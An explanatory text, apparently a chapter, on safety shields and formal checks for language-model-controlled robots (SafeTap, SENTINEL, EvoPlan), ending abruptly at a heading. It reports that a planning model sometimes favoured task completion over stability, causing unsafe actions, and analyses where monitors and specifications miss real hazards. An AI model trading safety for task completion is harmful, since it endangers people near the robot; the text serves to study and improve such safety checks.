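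A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one people need. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. But there is no agreed list of the rules a farm robot must follow, so someone has to decide to include the field's boundary and the people working nearby in the specification.

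## SafeTap: a guarantee that depends on a model of the terrain

To enforce rules about steep or slippery ground, a checker needs a model of the ground and how it can change. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) includes such a model in a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in English. The shield corrects any command that would break a temporal formula. The shielded robot broke none of the formulas in the experiments, but the simulated slope never changed faster than the formulas describe.

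### Seventeen bits for the robot and twenty for its surroundings

*SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to translate instructions into patterns that specify which feet touch the ground and when. A neural network then moved a real robot's legs to match the pattern. Rodríguez and Sánchez keep the foot patterns and use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate each command into 17 bits. The shield reads these bits along with 20 bits of sensor data.

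| Action field | Bits | Environment field | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground now | 4 | Terrain: flat, rocky, slippery or soft | 2 |
| Feet on the ground next | 4 | Slope, in levels | 5 |
| Gait: walk, trot, pace or gallop | 2 | Nearness of obstacles, 0 to 15 | 4 |
| Speed level, 0 to 15 | 4 | Wind strength | 4 |
| Turn left or right | 1 | Battery level | 4 |
| Crouch | 1 | External disturbance, yes or no | 1 |
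| Jump | 1 | | |

Because the fields hold numbers, a formula can contain a comparison such as speed ≤ 3. The vocabulary is still fixed, so no rule can cover a hazard that the fields omit, such as the weight on the robot's back. Two of the rules are:

- G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)
- G(slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)

Other rules forbid jumping on a low battery and require the robot to return to a walk at some point after a disturbance. The paper also lists formulas about the environment, including

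G(|X slope − slope| ≤ 2)

where X slope is the slope at the next step. It means that the slope changes by at most 2 levels from one step to the next. A step lasts 20 milliseconds.

### Synthesis as a game

The synthesis in the kitchen example searched for one sequence of steps, whereas reactive synthesis constructs a program that responds to events. It treats the environment as an opponent in an infinite game. In each turn, the environment sets the 20 sensor bits, then the robot sets the 17 action bits. The robot wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification.

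The winning region contains the situations from which the robot's side can win whatever the environment does. For bans, a program can compute the region by elimination. It starts with every situation that breaks no rule. It then removes any situation in which the environment can make a move that leaves the robot only replies that break a rule or lead to a removed situation, and repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. If the region is empty, the specification is unrealisable and no shield exists for it (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024, *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*).

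SafeTap synthesizes a controller before the robot starts. This controller could choose every action itself, but the shield uses the controller's action only when the proposed one would break the specification.

The two rules above make the game easy for the shield. It reads the terrain before it chooses an action, and each rule restricts only the current turn, so a slow speed or a different gait is always available. Even if the slope jumped from 0 to 31, the highest level five bits can hold, the shield would still satisfy both rules.

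Assumptions about the environment start to matter when the robot needs warning before the terrain changes. Suppose a developer adds two rules that are not in the paper. The first is that a galloping robot cannot go straight to a walk, so the step after a gallop must be a gallop or a trot. The second is that slopes above 8 rule out trotting as well as galloping. The table shows the slopes at which each gait is in the winning region.

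| Gait chosen now | Slope changes by at most 2 per step | Slope can change by any amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gallop | 0 to 6 | none |
| Trot | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| Walk or pace | any | any |

Galloping at slope 7 is unsafe because the next slope could be 9, where the robot's only options, a gallop or a trot, both break a rule. Without the assumption, this could happen from any slope, so the shield could never allow a gallop. Designers therefore have a good reason to assume a restricted environment, which lets the robot do more.

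Suppose the robot is galloping at slope 5 when it reaches an embankment at slope 12. Galloping was allowed at slope 5, but at slope 12 every reply breaks a rule.

### What the shield owes when the assumption fails

Synthesis usually uses one specification, A → R, in which A contains the assumptions about the environment and R contains the robot's rules. If the slope jumps by 7 levels, A is false, so A → R is vacuously satisfied, meaning it is true whatever the robot does, even if it gallops over the embankment.

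The environment may keep or break the assumptions, and the system may keep or break its rules. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) find that only one of these four combinations counts as a failure: the system breaks its rules while the environment keeps the assumptions. They describe a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a synthesised controller could stop serving all of them and still satisfy its specification.

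The plain implication is even weaker than this example suggests. The slope assumption covers the whole infinite trace, so a jump an hour from now already makes it false, and the formula then holds even if the robot breaks a rule now. GR(1), a widely used class of specifications, has a stricter interpretation. According to Bloem and colleagues, it requires the system to obey its bans at least until the environment breaks one of its own.

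A system can also cause the assumption to fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who then injures a player. *SafeTap*'s slope assumption has a milder version of this problem, because the slope under a robot on real ground changes mainly as the robot moves. At 1 metre per second, the faster of SayTap's two forward speeds, a robot covers 2 centimetres per step. If the ground steepens by three levels over those 2 centimetres, the robot breaks the assumption at that speed but would not at half the speed. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the system not be able to falsify an assumption trivially.

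Rodríguez and Sánchez state that the shielded robot is correct with respect to the specification however the environment changes. If the slope formula is an assumption in that specification, the statement is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow its rules after a sudden jump in slope. They also list abrupt increases in slope among the worst cases that the guarantee must cover, though the slope formula excludes any increase of more than 2 levels per step. The pedestrian checker avoided this problem by letting any sensor reading follow any other.

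### The results

The simulation used four versions of the robot: a light indoor model, a standard research model, a load carrier and an outdoor model. Each went through 120 randomised scenarios of 1,000 steps (20 seconds) in each of three settings. In the first, a person gave the commands; in the second, a planning model did; and in the third, the planning model also received English explanations of the shield's corrections. The table gives the total violations across the four robots.

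| Source of the commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planning model | 560 | 0 |
| Planning model with explanations | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, the robots committed about one violation per scenario. The planning model caused more violations than the person's commands did, which Rodríguez and Sánchez attribute to the model sometimes favoring task completion over stability. The explanations reduced the model's violations by about a third. In a separate test with scenarios ten times as long, they reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%.

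The shield took about a tenth of a millisecond per step. The paper reports 3.58 milliseconds for the language model's translation, which is much faster than a large hosted model normally responds. If translation takes longer on a real robot, the shield might be correcting a command that is already out of date.

Rodríguez and Sánchez also tried unusual commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", in 40 scenarios per robot. Violations fell from 123 to 0, and average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08 on the 15-level scale. The shield intervened 7.05% of the time on average. If that is a share of steps, the interventions can't account for the whole slowdown, because even lowering the speed by 15 levels in 7.05% of steps would reduce the average by only about 1.1. The paper does not explain the rest or report how often the robots followed the commands.

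### What the zeros show

As in the Safety Chip experiments, the simulator counted violations of the same formulas that the shield enforces. The zero violation counts are therefore evidence that the synthesis and the code work, but not that the formulas prevent falls.

The simulator also satisfied the slope assumption, so no run could show what happens when the assumption fails. Its slope was a random walk between 0 and 15 that changed by at most 2 levels per step and did not depend on the robot's speed. The type of terrain did change abruptly, about 50 times per scenario, but the rule about slippery ground does not require advance warning.

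A count of falls or near-falls would have been a more independent test. The paper tabulates "instability events" for the unusual commands, but it doesn't define them and gives figures only for the robots without the shield (17, 22, 29 and 36 for the four robots). The shielded robots may well have had fewer because they were slower, but a shield that changes the gait abruptly could also cause some.

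### From gallop to walk in one step

The rule against galloping on steep slopes applies to the gait field in the command. Suppose the robot is galloping at slope 8 when the slope rises to 9. The language model proposes galloping again, and the shield replaces the gallop with a walk. The table assumes that the legs need half a second to change gait.

| Time | Slope | Gait field | Legs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
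| 0 ms | 8 | gallop | galloping | holds |
| 20 ms | 9 | walk | starting to change | holds |
| 260 ms | 11 | walk | halfway through the change | holds |
| 520 ms | 12 | walk | walking | holds |

The formula holds throughout that half second, even though the robot spends most of it moving up a slope of 9 or more in a gait other than a walk. At 1 metre per second, it covers half a metre in that time.

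Half a second is realistic. One cycle of the legs in SayTap takes 24 to 28 steps, or 0.48 to 0.56 seconds, and the robot stood still between commands in the SayTap demonstration. *A Novel Multi-Gait Strategy for Stable and Efficient Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2024) set the transition between gaits to 0.5 seconds. In *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025), a real robot changed between four gaits without falling. However, its feet landed about 0.1 seconds off schedule in two of the gaits, and it took up to a second to reach the commanded speed.

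The delay affects the rule about slippery ground too. SafeTap's simulator changed the terrain every 0.4 seconds on average. A robot that needs up to a second to slow down would often still be going too fast when the ground became slippery, although its speed field would already be 3 or less.

If a developer put the delay into the game, the slope assumption would be too weak to allow any galloping. Starting from level 0, the slope could pass level 8 in five steps, but the legs need 25, so a gallop would be a losing move even on flat ground. The developer would need a stricter assumption, for example that the slope changes by at most 2 levels in half a second, and real ground is more likely to break it.

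### Limits that the authors give

Rodríguez and Sánchez call the work a first step towards deployment. All their experiments were in simulation, and they expect problems on real hardware from sensor noise, foot contact with the ground, and the mismatch between discrete levels and continuous quantities. They are working on a physical robot, but not the one in SayTap, because its code is not public.

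Noise alone can break the slope assumption, since two inaccurate readings in a row may differ by 3 levels on even ground. It can also make the shield apply the wrong rule, for example allowing a gallop because a slope of 9 reads as 8.

SafeTap synthesises a shield instead of a complete controller because a small, finite model cannot faithfully represent terrain, contact and uncertain perception. This is a good reason to leave most decisions to other software, but the shield's own decisions still depend on such a model.

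### Monitoring the assumptions

A program can monitor the slope assumption by comparing each reading with the previous one. Deciding what the robot should do after a breach is harder. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, turned a specification's assumptions into a monitor and tested it on a real wheeled robot that carried a cup between two tables. One assumption was that the cup could become full or empty only while it stood on a table. When the researchers changed its status from full to empty while the robot was holding it, the monitor stopped the robot. The system then took 0.4 seconds to relax the assumption to allow this change. The robot's existing skills were no longer sufficient for the task, so the system took another 10.7 seconds to find new ones. Another breach, caused by a moved obstacle, took 16 seconds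 to repair.

A wheeled robot can stand still for 16 seconds, but that is 800 time steps for SafeTap's robot (0.4 seconds is 20), so it would need a safe way to stop before any repair could begin. Language models can speed up repairs, but not enough to remove that need. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) prompted a model to propose new skills and checked them with a formal tool. In a small factory this took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 seconds for the earlier method. In three larger settings the earlier method did not finish within 3,000 seconds, while the new one failed in only one run.

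Repairs can also weaken the robot's rules. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests a shield for a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no setting of the pump satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. The system pauses the controller, searches for a weaker specification and builds a new shield from it. The repaired rule requires the pump to run at high water only when there is no methane.

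When the assumption was broken, a learning agent with a fixed shield for both rules never succeeded, while the agent with the adaptive shield always did. But success meant satisfying the repaired rules, so the agent could score 100% while the water stayed high. Georgescu and colleagues therefore also required the water to clear eventually, which requires a new assumption that the methane repeatedly disappears for at least two steps at a time.

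### Planning for a wrong model

Designers can choose a fallback before the robot starts. In the embankment example, they could let the robot trot on a steep slope for one step if it has no legal move. Bloem and colleagues review more general methods. One synthesises a system that follows its rules through up to k breaches of the assumptions, provided a long enough period without breaches follows. Another adds recovery moves for breaches from which the system can still return to normal. Neither method helps with breaches beyond those it was designed for.

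*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes checks for unnecessary assumptions in a specification and for how well the specification tolerates violations of its assumptions. For SafeTap's rules about slippery ground and galloping, the first check would show that the slope assumption is unnecessary.

A probabilistic model estimates how often the slope jumps instead of assuming that it never does. Even rare jumps add up at 50 steps per second. If the chance of a jump is 1 in 100,000 per step, a robot that walks for an hour takes 180,000 steps and will encounter nearly two jumps on average.

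Shields for such models have weaker guarantees. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which the probability of ever reaching a bad state must stay below a limit. A common design blocks any action that raises the risk by more than a set factor. The paper shows that this design provides no safety guarantee, because several actions that are each allowed can together push the risk over the limit.

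They also prove that no shield can both keep every planner within the limit and never interfere with one that is already within it. In their example, the limit is 50% and the robot is equally likely to end up in either of two places. Each place offers a safe action and one that always ends badly. A planner that takes the bad action in only one place stays within the limit, but a planner that takes it in both does not. The shield has no information about what the planner would have done in the other place, so it must sometimes either block the acceptable planner or allow the unacceptable one.

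Heck and colleagues construct shields that always keep the risk within the limit, but they also block some acceptable planners. This guarantee holds only within the assumed model, so if slopes jump more often than the designer estimated, the real risk can exceed the limit.

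## SENTINEL: the same agents judged by plan and by simulated motion

SafeTap's experiments checked the fields of each command but not how the robot's legs carried it out. SENTINEL, a framework by Zhan and colleagues, tests household agents on both plan and motion. A language model translates safety rules into temporal logic, writes plans under those rules and carries out tasks in a simulator, and a program checks each stage against formulas. SENTINEL doesn't block any actions during these tests, so its scores show how the agents behave without a shield.

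Three models from mid-2025 produced safe plans 73.9% to 96.5% of the time, but only 5.7% to 15.4% of their simulated executions of long tasks were safe. The plan test and the execution test used different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure how often safe plans became unsafe when executed. The individual runs are better evidence because they show how an acceptable plan turned into an unsafe motion.

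### From a list of hazards to formulas

The rules come from a database of object categories. One expert tagged the categories with hazards, such as "dangerous appliance" for ovens, and another checked the tags. Four specialists wrote general templates, such as "a dangerous appliance that is on must eventually be off." A program then fills in the objects from each scene, so a kitchen with an oven and a toaster gets one formula for each. Human annotators write the matching English sentences.

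In the first test, the model receives the English sentence, the objects and the available predicates, and has to write the formula. The scoring program uses Büchi automata, as model checking does, to search for a trace that satisfies either the model's formula or the reference formula but not both. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, even if they look different. For example, G(oven_on → ¬paper_near) and G ¬(oven_on ∧ paper_near) count as the same rule.

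GPT-5 wrote an equivalent formula for 51.4% of the rules, Claude Sonnet 4 for 82.1% and DeepSeek V3.1 for 84.5%. Nearly all of GPT-5's errors were in bans, of which it translated only 36.7% correctly, compared with 99.3% of the rules about order. Bans with a condition, such as "no paper near the stove while it is on", were harder for the models than unconditional ones.

Some of these errors may be harmless. An automaton treats next_to(towel, candle) and next_to(candle, towel) as unrelated symbols, so a formula that lists the objects in the other order fails the test unless the program first rewrites it in a standard form.

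### Plans checked in VirtualHome

The second test uses VirtualHome, the simulator from the Safety Chip experiments. A plan here is a list of subgoals, predicates that should become true in order, such as "the saucepan is on the oven". Zhan and colleagues sampled five plans per task. One program searches the available actions for a sequence that leads from each subgoal to the next, and rejects the plan if there is none. Another evaluates the formulas on the list of subgoals. The table shows the share of safe plans for three versions of the prompt.

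| Model | Rules as formulas | Rules in English | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.9% | 71.8% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 90.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.5% | 94.2% | 83.4% |

Formulas improved on plain English by at most 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5 reached the goal in 68.2% of its plans and did so safely in 67.7%. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its successful plans were unsafe, so its low score does not mean that it often reached the goal by breaking a rule.

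The published prompt for one cooking task includes a goal and a rule that no plan can satisfy together. The goal requires the oven to be on, with a saucepan on top, at the end of the plan. The rule, G(ON(oven) → F OFF(oven)), fails on a finite trace if the oven is still on at the last position. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the goal safely in 84.6% of its plans, so either few tasks have this conflict or the checker is less strict than the prompt, perhaps because it accepts a goal that the plan reaches and later undoes.

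High plan scores also depend on the kind of hazard. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compared 23 models on 1,044 difficult planning tasks. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 wrote executable plans more than 99% of the time, but their safety precision was 81.4% and 56.7%, respectively. In one unsafe plan, a kitchen robot salts a dish without checking how salty it already is.

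### The oven and the kitchen paper

Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the levels with an agent that cuts vegetables, cooks them in the oven and serves them. Two of its rules are:

- G(OvenOn → F OvenOff), which means that an oven that is on must eventually be off.
- G(OvenOn → ¬Nearby(Oven, KitchenPaper)), which means that there is no kitchen paper near the oven while it is on.

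A plan-level check can determine whether a plan follows the first rule. In the checker's model, only the robot's steps operate the oven, so the checker can tell from the subgoals whether "off" follows "on".

The second rule depends on whether a roll of paper is near the oven, which the plan may never mention. The checker takes the value of Nearby from the description of the starting scene and keeps it until a subgoal changes it. Suppose the robot moves the paper and puts it on the counter, a hand's width from the oven. The plan records only that the paper is on the counter, so the rule passes wherever on the counter the paper is, but with the paper this close, the rule is broken in the kitchen as soon as the oven is turned on.

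SENTINEL's rules for VirtualHome include NEXT_TO, so the checker can reject a plan that explicitly puts a flammable object next to a lit burner. But if a plan says only "on the counter", the checker cannot work out how many centimetres separate the paper from the oven. In SENTINEL's simulated version of this task, both branches broke a rule. One had paper near the oven while it was on, and in the other the agent broke a rule about holding the knife.

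Like any verified plan, this one passes the first rule on the assumption that actions work as the action model describes. If the robot's hand slips off the dial, the oven stays on even though the plan passed.

The knife rule shows another difference between the levels. It includes G(KnifeHeld → X Cut), which the paper explains as requiring a cut right after the robot picks up a knife. If KnifeHeld is true only at the pick-up, the subgoals "pick up knife, cut, put down knife" satisfy this formula. In a simulated run, the robot picks up the knife and walks to the counter before it cuts. The step after the pick-up is then walking, so the formula fails even though the robot followed the plan. Formulas that use X ("next") therefore need a fixed definition of a step.

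### Executions in AI2-THOR

The third test uses AI2-THOR, a household simulator in which objects have positions and can collide. The test has 211 scenes, with 120 short tasks and 91 long ones. Some tasks are a single action, such as switching on a microwave in view. The long ones come from ALFRED, a collection of household instructions for this simulator. Zhan and colleagues placed hazards along the agent's route or at its destination.

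Each text-only agent receives a list of objects and their coordinates, writes subgoals, and converts them into actions. When an action specifies a destination, a conventional path planner computes the shortest route. The table gives the share of safe results when the rules are written as formulas in the prompt. The 2026 version of the paper added GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but gives no separate figures for them on long tasks.

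| Model | Safe plans (VirtualHome) | Safe executions, 91 long tasks | Safe executions, all 211 tasks | Safe and completed, all 211 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.9% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 5.7% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.5% | 15.4% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | – | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | – | 55.0% | 41.2% |

The 73.9% and 10.3% in the first row come from different sets of tasks, although the paper gives 91 as the number of long tasks in both tests. The plans were for VirtualHome tasks, which mainly concern the order of symbolic steps, and the executions were for ALFRED tasks with added hazards. The rules also differed, since the AI2-THOR rules include distances and collisions. Measuring the loss between plan and execution would require the same tasks and rules at both levels.

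In AI2-THOR, GPT-5 was safe in 86.4% of its runs on short tasks and 10.3% on long ones. Long tasks offer more opportunities to break a rule, but they also had different hazards, so length may not explain the whole difference.

The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek V3.1 had the safest plans of the five models and GPT-5 the least safe, but GPT-5 was much safer than DeepSeek V3.1 in execution. Each level used different tasks, so this does not prove that plan scores are uninformative, but a developer could not have used them to choose the safer agent for AI2-THOR.

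Putting the rules in the prompt helped much less here than it did with plans. The share of runs that were both safe and complete rose from 22.9% to 30.8% for GPT-5, but fell from 19.6% to 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 21.0% to 15.0% for DeepSeek V3.1. Claude Sonnet 4 completed fewer tasks, and its safety rate barely changed.

An agent can look safe because it completes few tasks, just as a plan that does nothing can. Gemma 3, a small open model that received camera images as well as text, was safe in 87.6% of its runs on long tasks but completed only 4.8% of them.

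The newer models are clearly better, but even GPT-5.5 was both safe and successful in only about half of its runs. A different test, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), assesses decisions in 844 visual scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than GPT-5.5, had the highest complete decision accuracy of the reference models in that test, at 56.1% for single scenes and 61.5% for longer sequences. These figures aren't comparable with SENTINEL's, but they suggest that safe behavior in physical settings is still difficult for recent models.

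### How the runs became unsafe

Some failures came from details that the language model added to its actions. A subgoal such as "the mug is on the counter" does not specify where on the counter, but an action may need an exact location. Zhan and colleagues found that raw coordinates from a model can send the controller, the software that moves the robot, along an unsafe path.

Other failures came from the controller itself. In 20 tasks, the agent had to carry a lit candle through a bathroom and put it down, and the rule was that a lit candle must never be within half a metre of anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts was both safe and successful. In one, the controller carried the candle past a towel because its path planner minimises distance and has no information about fire. The subgoals were to pick up the candle and place it on the target, and they contained no step to correct.

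Zhan and colleagues then added a shield that puts out the candle when a flammable object comes into view nearby. This made the run past the towel safe, but most of the candle tasks still failed. The shield missed towels outside the camera's view and did not prevent collisions with doors. It would also defeat a task that needs the candle for light.

Placement caused further violations. Agents put containers of water next to phones, which led to a spill, and put a burning candle beside paper. In another scene, the agent placed a kettle on a stove near a phone. It could have moved the phone first or chosen a burner at least 0.5 units away, but a plan that contains only "kettle on stove" does not specify which burner to use.

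In a fourth case, the agent picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet. The plan looked safe, but opening the cabinet with the bottle in hand caused a collision. Reversing the order might not help, because the open cabinet could block the agent's way to the bottle. Neither action is wrong by itself, but the two conflict because of the geometry.

Real robot arms have the same problem. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) describes an arm whose built-in functions execute each reach correctly, but the combined reaches cause collisions. The paper's planner works out which cells of space the arm will pass through and rejects the plan if any is unsafe. The guarantee holds as long as the arm's positioning error stays within the margin the planner adds around obstacles. *EvoPlan* (2026) also checks the route before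 the robot moves, then monitors the measured motion.

SENTINEL's experiment on real hardware involved a hazard that a plan can describe. A Franka robot arm had to heat corn in a microwave that already contained a metal can, without leaving metal inside. A safe plan removes the can first, and a plan can describe this hazard because "can in microwave" is an ordinary predicate that the arm's steps change. Zhan and colleagues call this a preliminary case study. They leave larger tests to future work, which would have to deal with noisy perception and imprecise movement.

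SENTINEL's execution scores also depend on its rules, so harm that no rule describes counts as safe. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, describes SENTINEL's trajectory level as "lightweight" and cites an alternative, OopsieVerse, which judges safety from the damage the simulator records.

### A tree of sampled runs

The same prompt can lead a language model to different actions, so one run is weak evidence of how an agent behaves. SENTINEL samples five runs per task and merges them into a computation tree, where runs that begin with the same states share a path until they diverge.

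The checker evaluates the tree with computation tree logic (CTL), which adds A ("on all paths from here") and E ("on at least one path from here") to the temporal operators. The oven rule becomes AG(OvenOn → AF OvenOff), so wherever the oven is on, every path from that point must reach a state where it is off. The checker searches the tree from the root and returns the path to any violation.

Every path from the root to the end of a branch is one of the sampled runs, so "on all paths" means "in all five runs". For rules of this kind, checking the tree gives the same result as checking each run separately. The one possible exception is a run that stops early at a state another run passes through. The merged tree has no end point there, so the check could miss an oven left on at that moment unless the program marks where each run stopped.

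The tree speeds up checking because the checker evaluates shared states only once. Checking 100 runs took 0.82 seconds with the tree and 18 seconds one run at a time.

An earlier version of the paper described the method as covering "*all* potential execution outcomes". The latest version states that the method gives no formal safety guarantee and compares it with statistical model checking, which uses random runs to estimate how likely a system is to satisfy a rule.

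### What five runs can support

A violation in the tree is a real violation in the simulator, and the path shows how to reproduce it. Finding no violation is weaker evidence. If an agent breaks a rule in 20% of its runs, and the runs are independent, five runs will all be clean with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. After five clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the true violation rate is still 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Bringing that limit below 1% would take 299 clean runs.

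Even those calculations are optimistic for language-model agents, because they assume that every run comes from the same random process. An agent's behavior changes with the prompt, the sampling settings and the model version, so a clean result may no longer apply after an update. Dantas and colleagues also note that standard temporal logic has only the verdicts "satisfied" and "not satisfied", although the safety of such agents is probabilistic.

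In the kitchen example, suppose the person who may switch on the stove does so with a probability of 5% at each step. A run breaks the rule only if the person does this during one of the last two steps, which happens 9.75% of the time. Five sampled runs would all miss the fault about 60% of the time, but exhaustive search finds it however rarely the person touches the stove.

Zhan and colleagues chose sampling because they consider exhaustive search infeasible for a household simulator. The number of states grows exponentially, and there is no manageable way to represent camera images as symbols. Tools that compute exact probabilities would also require the probability that a language model chooses each action.

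Sampling can reveal faults that nobody put in a model. In AI2-THOR, the simulator's physics produced the collision between the wine bottle and the cabinet, though nobody had listed it as a possible transition.

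## EvoPlan: rules about measured motion

SENTINEL's agents could follow an acceptable plan and still carry a lit candle past a towel, because "candle on the counter" does not specify a distance. A rule about distance in metres can cover such a case. *EvoPlan*, a planner that a team at Texas A&M University published in July 2026 and revised in November, learns such rules from recordings and checks a robot's routes against them. The "spatio-temporal guarantees" in its title depend on accurate sensing, on predictions of how people will move and on the habits of the drivers in the recordings.

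### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

The rules are in signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. STL describes signals, quantities such as speed or distance that vary continuously with time. Each predicate uses a function μ that turns the robot's state x into a number, and the predicate is true when μ(x) ≥ 0. For a rule about staying at least 0.40 m from a person at distance d, μ is d − 0.40. The temporal operators can have time limits, as in the ten-second version of the doorway rule.

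Besides a verdict, STL gives a robustness score, which measures how far a signal is from breaking the rule. In Tumova and colleagues' definition, the score of a predicate is μ, "not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "Always" takes the smallest score over the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a robot takes ten readings a second of its distance to a person, and the rule is G(d ≥ 0.40).

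| Time | Measured distance | Margin over 0.40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.60 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.50 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.42 m | 0.02 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.47 m | 0.07 m |

The score is the smallest margin, 0.02 m. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a signal with a positive score satisfies the formula and one with a negative score violates it. The size of the score also shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. If each reading is accurate to within 1 cm, the robot kept the required distance at all four moments. If the error can reach 3 cm, the true distance at 0.2 s may have been 0.39 m, which would violate the rule.

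This precision makes verification harder. Tumova and colleagues note that verification problems for STL are generally undecidable, meaning no program can solve all of them. A program can still evaluate a formula on one given trajectory, as EvoPlan does, but the result covers only that trajectory.

### Between two readings

At 1 m/s, a robot covers 10 cm between readings. In the example, the distance could have fallen from 0.42 m to 0.395 m and risen again to 0.47 m within the last tenth of a second. The robot would then have broken the rule even though its score was +0.02 m.

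If the distance never changes faster than v, and the readings d₁ and d₂ are T seconds apart, the distance could fall as low as (d₁ + d₂ − vT)/2 between readings. A recorded run therefore satisfies the rule throughout if every reading is at least 0.40 + vT/2, or 0.45 m here. A robot that checks its distance as it moves needs a margin of vT, or 10 cm, above 0.40 m because it does not have the next reading yet. After the reading of 0.42 m, the distance could drop to 0.32 m before the next one. If the person also walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the two margins double to 10 cm for the recorded run and 20 cm for the moving robot.

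### Rules learned from human drivers

EvoPlan's thresholds were learned from data rather than chosen by hand. For rules about moving among people, the data came from SCAND, a collection of recordings in which people steer robots along pavements by remote control. These recordings contain only acceptable driving, so the system creates bad examples by altering them, for instance by making the robot speed or crowd someone ahead. A language model adds one more violation to each clip. An evolutionary search then edits formulas, favoring short ones with high robustness on the original recordings and low robustness on the altered versions.

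The resulting formula joins 17 clauses with "and", and each clause begins with "always". Four of them are:

- G(speed ≤ 2.603), in metres per second.
- G(ped_clearance ≥ 0.500), the distance in metres to the nearest pedestrian.
- G(ttc ≥ 0.452), where ttc is the time to collision, the number of seconds until contact at the current closing speed.
- G(crowd_count ≥ 3 ∨ min_clearance ≥ 0.6), which requires 0.6 m of space unless at least three people are nearby.

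The thresholds match the most extreme values in the recordings, so the formula forbids the robot to do anything more extreme than the human drivers did. The limit is half a metre because some driver came that close, and nobody showed that this distance is safe. The search could have included deadlines, but this formula has none.

The score also mixes units. A margin of 0.05 could mean 5 cm of space or 0.05 seconds before a collision, so its size is hard to interpret without knowing which clause produced it.

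### From a plan to checked waypoints

EvoPlan's language model writes a plan in PDDL. A conventional validator checks the preconditions and the goal, and returns any failing step to the model for repair. With the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3, this loop solved 98.5% of 134 household tasks in a text simulation. For a mobile robot, the navigation program Nav2 then turns each "move" step into a series of waypoints.

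The system computes the rule's robustness score on those waypoints before the robot moves. If the score is negative, it rejects the step, keeps the steps before it and replans from the updated state. This check applies to predicted motion. During the actual motion, a monitor recomputes the score from measurements and reports problems to the planner, such as a blocked route, but it detects a breach only after it has happened.

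The system does not check a step's symbolic effects in this way. After sending the waypoints, it records the effects listed in the action model without confirming that they occurred.

### Results in simulation

The learned rules can also shield a different planner. At each step, the shield predicts the next readings under the planner's proposed action. If the predicted score is negative and a collision seems close, it simulates each available action several steps ahead and chooses the one with the best score. The team tested this on a vision-language model driving a simulated car, with rules learned from driving logs, and on two networks steering a robot among people indoors. The indoor tests covered 1,839 episodes for each network.

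| Test | Measure | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Car | Red lights run | 13 | 3 |
| Car | Routes completed | 32 | 30 |
| Indoor robot, recurrent network | Episodes ended by a collision | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| Indoor robot, recurrent network | Successful episodes | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Indoor robot, simpler network | Episodes ended by a collision | 30.1% | 5.2% |
| Indoor robot, simpler network | Successful episodes | 32.1% | 32.7% |

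The shield prevented many collisions and reduced task performance only slightly. The indoor simulator supplied the exact positions of people, so poor sensing did not cause the remaining collisions. The shield assumes people keep walking at a constant velocity, and it chooses the best action available even if every option has a negative score. For the recurrent network, 297 of the 341 remaining collisions involved someone whose path crossed the robot's from the side or rear.

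The team also ran the full system on a simulated Jackal, the wheeled robot from the pedestrian example, making five deliveries in a factory with 9 to 15 pedestrians. Four runs had no collision. In the fifth, a dense group left no acceptable route, and the robot hit a pedestrian. In two of the collision-free runs, the robot came within 0.40 m and 0.37 m of a pedestrian, closer than the learned limit of 0.50 m. With 50 pedestrians, the robot averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

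### On the real Jackal

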